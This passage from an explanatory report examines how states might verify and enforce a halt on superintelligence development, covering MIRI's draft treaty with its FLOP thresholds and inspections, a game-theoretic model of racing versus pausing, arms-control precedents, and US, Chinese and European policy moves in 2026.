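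Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. That gain and a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would cut the power needed for the same training from 130 megawatts to under 6 in two years. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, so the hidden site would use less power than hundreds of ordinary ones.

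The limit might last longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. If most improvements are like this, they would help a small hidden cluster less, and a ban on large training runs would also slow the progress that weakens the ban.

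On the other hand, an average rate hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress in one step. AI systems now speed up research too, so future progress may be faster than past rates. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably couldn't control AI by controlling compute. They would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

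### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The US and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

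The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approved techniques, and only if American and Chinese inspectors on site both agree |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions such as medical systems |

DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would stop developers from repeating training runs they have already done. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and because algorithms might improve before the treaty took effect. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

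Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach 10^24 in under three hours, so inspectors would have to know what the declared chips were doing as well as where they were.

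The draft gives inspectors several ways to find out what chips are doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so slow connections let people use a model but not train one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

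A country suspected of hiding a site would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's request. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Violators would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. As a last resort, members could sabotage AI projects, seize chips or launch military strikes on data centres, including in countries that hadn't signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

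### Where the draft could fail

Under the MIRI draft, an inspection of a suspected site requires the agreement of every council member. The council's first members would be the US and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would continue to spy on each other, and a veto would look suspicious, but the other side might still lack proof. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

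Enforcement against the two leaders would also be extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the US would be much harder to believe, and carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

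The research ban is even harder to check. The draft prohibits work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the limits on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

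A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would be difficult to find and could pass the 10^24 limit in about four months. With 2025 algorithms, its owners would get a model no better than existing ones. They could build something much more dangerous only if somebody had found better algorithms, so the scheme's safety depends on the research ban.

By late 2026 the weakest part of Scher and colleagues' proposal was probably the permission to keep using existing models. They allowed this because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. A government could now use permitted models for forbidden research at a declared site, without training anything. Scher and colleagues foresaw that controls would then have to cover how people use models, which would be more invasive. Inspectors would have to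 distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming, perhaps by reading what users asked the models to do.

Carlsmith points out that better algorithms would also make any compute that escaped the treaty more powerful every year. The MIRI draft supports his point that approving further progress is harder to arrange than halting it. To approve a training run, the technical body must examine the run's code and data, and it must share all the information it receives with both the US and China. An American company that applied for approval might therefore expose its best methods to Chinese rivals. Either country could also veto a relaxation of the limits, even if most scientists considered it safe.

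### When a state would rather pause

Even perfect inspections would be useless if states preferred to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that a pause can be in a state's own interest. Their preprint comes mainly from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

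In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence and ruins both states. A state that pauses builds more slowly and safely. The result depends on four parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
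- The cost of losing control, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Let q be the chance that the *other* state wins in that case, and let r be the 15% risk from racing. A state will then pause if its rival also pauses, provided that:

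C ≥ (W/r) · (1 − e^(−r/σ)) · q − 1

It will pause even if its rival races, provided that:

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) · (e^(r/σ) − 1) · q − 1

These conditions produce four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C:

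| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose two evenly matched states both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good. They are then in the Trust range, where each would pause if it were sure the other had, so treaty verification could get both to pause. If one state is well ahead, at a gap of 0.2, the same belief leads to Subversion, where the follower races even when it knows the leader has paused. Inspections aren't enough in that case, and the leader has to offer the follower something or threaten it.

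Sharing the benefits makes a pause easier. For evenly matched states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the point at which they would match each other's pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because neither state can be confident of winning a race.

The figures also depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried only a 5% risk, evenly matched states would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, before they would match a pause. A more serious limitation is that a pause in the model eliminates the risk completely and still ends with one state building a superintelligence. A treaty like MIRI's could last for decades without producing a winner, and people might still not know how to build a superintelligence safely when it ended.

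Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments don't act like single players. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. The model also gives both states the same C, but in practice each leader acts on their own beliefs about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards, as evidence that governments were taking the danger more seriously. But Trump has called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax. If both states put C near zero, they race in every row of the table.

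### Lessons from arms control

Earlier treaties suggest that states agree to limits they can check. In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect, and kept testing underground. The MIRI draft's limit on training runs resembles the 150-kiloton cap that the US and the Soviet Union placed on underground tests in a 1974 treaty.

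In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides went on fitting several to each. A limit on AI chips has the same gap, because an inspector can count the chips but can't easily see how much ability better algorithms get out of each one. The START treaty limited warheads too, with on-site inspections and shared data from missile tests, but it wasn't signed until 1991, 19 years after SALT I. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit on chips could become almost useless in less than half that time.

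The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. It took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

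Large training runs resemble missile launchers in that both need big, expensive installations that are visible from above. Research on algorithms more closely resembles biological weapons research, because a few people can do it in an ordinary-looking building. The Soviet case supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, but the defector did not come forward until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

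Even a successful treaty can fail to stop some states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues say experts generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. People have survived those four failures, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty against it would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

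### American law and politics

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most restrictive bill so far. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, companies could be forced to dissolve under what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty".

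The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than Bostrom's. According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could include systems close to the ones companies already sell. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, which requires a system to exceed people in most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Courts would have to settle the difference, and companies would have a strong reason to argue that their models fell outside the ban. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement.

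Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was speaking only for himself. The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. It would apply only in the US, but it would also tell the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the US would have about six months to get such an agreement before a Chinese company caught up.

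Some members of Congress wanted less drastic measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up existing AI oversight bills. In June, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

Trump also preferred voluntary measures after the September warnings. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Those measures might catch careless work, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops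 AI, and no court can enforce the accord.

The accord's title doesn't mean the government had adopted Bostrom's concept. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that official documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because, he said, "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Common Dreams quotes him on superintelligence: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

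### China, Europe and the public

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and neither name implies a commitment to slow AI development.

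Chinese companies also aim to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used his announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The plan is good evidence that China would not automatically follow an American pause, but it doesn't show whether China's government would accept a mutual one.

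European governments weren't close to limiting the pace of development either. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The British government's September update on its AI plans listed no bill on frontier models, but a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law a week later.

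American voters were more cautious than their government. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute has an interest in that result, but Roussel and colleagues cite 2023 polls that also found concern about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and in a YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it might cause human extinction.

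These polls don't show how much people would give up for a slowdown. Agreeing that a dangerous technology should be safe first is easier than accepting slower growth, higher prices or a Chinese lead. The polls also came before the attack on Hugging Face and the industry's calls to slow down, so they can't show how those events changed people's minds.

Governments could start with much less than a ban. Scher and colleagues describe a path that begins with joint declarations and chip tracking, then moves on to direct lines between senior officials, confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. The incident channel fits the early part of this path. The US and China could next exchange lists of their largest data centres. This would reveal few secrets, because each side's intelligence agencies probably know where most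 of the other's are. Each country could then compare the other's list with its own intelligence and learn how well it can check before it has to rely on a treaty.
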